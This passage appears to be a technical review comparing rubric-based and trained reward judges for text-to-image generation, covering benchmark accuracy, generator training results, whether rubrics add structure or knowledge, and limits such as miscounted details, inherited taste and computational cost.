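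AutoRubric-T2I scored lower than HPSv3 on HPSv3's own test. HPSv3 scored 74.0%, compared with 70.0% for Gemini-3-Flash and 63.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B using rules learned from the same data set. RubricRM beat HPSv3 even on the older GenAI-Bench pairs, scoring 74.1% against 70.9%, and roughly matched Gemini 3.1 Pro (73.9%), which had written its training examples.

AutoRubric-T2I mainly makes single-image scoring more accurate. Its rules raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy on single images from 62.1% (counting ties as half correct) to 71.4%, about the same as when it compares images directly. Part of this gain probably comes from using probabilities, which rarely tie, instead of whole-number scores.

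Single-image scores are also convenient for training. Kao and colleagues trained separate versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 and on their rules, as applied by Qwen3-VL-8B. On short UniGenBench++ prompts, training on HPSv3 lowered the generator's score from 61.0 to 58.8, while training on the rules raised it to 62.7. Thirty people chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, and they picked the rule-trained version's image 44.8% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. With so few prompts, the result could partly reflect which ones the researchers chose.

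### Separate scores from a trained model

LLaVA-Reward, by Zhou and colleagues, scores separate qualities without written criteria. It uses a small vision-language model with interchangeable sets of added parameters, one each for faithfulness, defects, safety and overall preference. A small network computes the score from the model's internal representation of the prompt and image, so the model doesn't generate any text. This is much faster than writing out reasons, but rating a new quality requires training a new set of parameters.

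On *MJ-Bench*'s faithfulness pairs, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 67.5% with almost no ties. That is about four points above HPSv2.1 and five above GPT-4o when their ties count as half correct. On visual defects, LLaVA-Reward scored 94.3%, slightly below GPT-4o's 98.7%.

One of the design's additions lets the scoring network refer back to the original image features, which can fade as the model processes the text. In the 4-billion-parameter version, this addition raised accuracy on safety from 39.7% to 55.2% and on defects from 87.3% to 91.1%, but lowered it on faithfulness from 68.2% to 66.1%. These figures count ties as errors.

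The reasoning judge UnifiedReward-Think (also called UnifiedReward-Thinking) applies the same criteria to every prompt. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports that it scored 66.0% on RewardBench 2, compared with 59.8% for the original UnifiedReward. In Kan and colleagues' tests, a newer version scored 65.5%, while UnifiedReward-Flex, which adapts its assessment to the prompt, scored 69.2% and RubricRM scored 72.0%. Adapting the criteria may explain the higher scores, but the judges also differ in their training data and underlying models.

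### Do judges lack structure or knowledge?

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* claims that judges already encode human preferences and mainly lack a structured way to apply them. The best evidence is that a written rubric improves a judge without changing its parameters. A rubric cannot improve a model's vision, so the judge must already have been able to detect at least some of the differences it had ignored or underweighted.

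Because the rubric comes from labelled human choices, it gives the judge information about what those people cared about, as well as a structure to follow. Researchers could isolate the effect of structure by comparing this rubric with an equally detailed one that a model wrote without seeing any labels.

The content of the rubric affects the judge's accuracy. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge on HPDv3, accuracy was 75.9% with no rubric, 77.5% with a structured rubric written by Qwen3-VL-8B and 79.2% with a structured rubric written by Gemini itself. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, a rubric built from one candidate per labelled pair raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.8%, and one built from 20 candidates raised it to 74.4%.

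Adding a rubric also did little to close the gap between strong and weak judges. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Qwen3-VL-8B by 17.5 points without a rubric and by 16.2 points with one. This suggests that a lack of structure is not the main reason weak judges do worse.

RubricRM provides further evidence, with a similar complication. Before any reinforcement learning, Kan and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B on preference labels alone and another on the same pairs with rubrics. The labels-only version scored 66.4% on RewardBench 2, no better than the untrained model, while the rubric version scored 70.3%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rubrics and scores, so the rubric version also learned from a much stronger judge.

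Differences in how instructions are worded make small gains from rubrics harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL-8B's unaided accuracy on RewardBench 2 is 57.6% in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, 59.4% in Kao and colleagues' study and 61.2% in Kan and colleagues'. The papers probably used different instructions. The 3.6-point range is about as large as most of the gains from rubrics, so some of those gains may come from replacing a poor instruction with a better one.

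Ban and colleagues' comparison with and without the dependency rule is the clearest test of structure alone, because the questions and the judge stayed the same. The rule helped modestly. Together, the results support the claim that judges do not fully use their existing visual abilities and knowledge, but that better perception and better information about people's preferences matter at least as much. This is a weaker claim than the paper's.

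### Miscounts, taste and cost

A checklist cannot correct a judge's perception. When asked whether the god in the Vishnu picture had exactly eight arms, Gemini-3-Flash answered no, while Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen3.5-27B answered yes. Each model's answer stayed the same whether it received the questions one at a time or together, so at least one model consistently misjudged the number. The checklist does show which question the judges disagree on, so a developer can send that question to a person or a specialised counting program. Asking how many arms there are, a neutral question like FineGRAIN's, might also help.

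Criteria derived from people's choices can also reproduce their taste. The rubric printed in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* has ten themes with four tips each, mostly about realistic lighting, texture, anatomy and colour. None of the tips covers whether the image contains the requested objects or the right number of them. One tip favours scenes without "surreal or impossible elements", which would penalise an image that faithfully follows a surreal prompt. A developer can find and delete a written rule like this much more easily than a preference hidden in HPSv3's parameters.

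Kao and colleagues' results show that rules learned from one dataset can work better on that dataset's test than rules learned from another. Without learned rules, Gemini-3-Flash scored 65.6% on HPSv3's test. Its score rose to 70.0% with rules learned from HPSv3's data, but only to 66.8% with rules learned from Pick-a-Pic. On Pick-a-Pic's test, the Pick-a-Pic rules did slightly better than the HPSv3 rules (70.3% against 69.0%).

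Readable criteria may not be the real reasons for a choice. RubricRM's teacher model wrote each rubric with the preferred image already identified, so it was explaining a known answer. When Kan and colleagues had three models write rubrics for the same labelled pairs, only about half of the criteria overlapped on average, so different explanations can fit the same preference.

Asking a judge each question separately can take a lot of computation. AutoRubric-T2I runs its judge 20 times per image, which Kao and colleagues estimate takes about 3,400 times as much computation as a CLIP-based scorer. A training run with 40,000 images needs 800,000 judgments. Asking all the questions at once takes less computation, and Ban and colleagues found it slightly more accurate than asking them one at a time. Their typical training setup still used 40 graphics processors just to run the judge.
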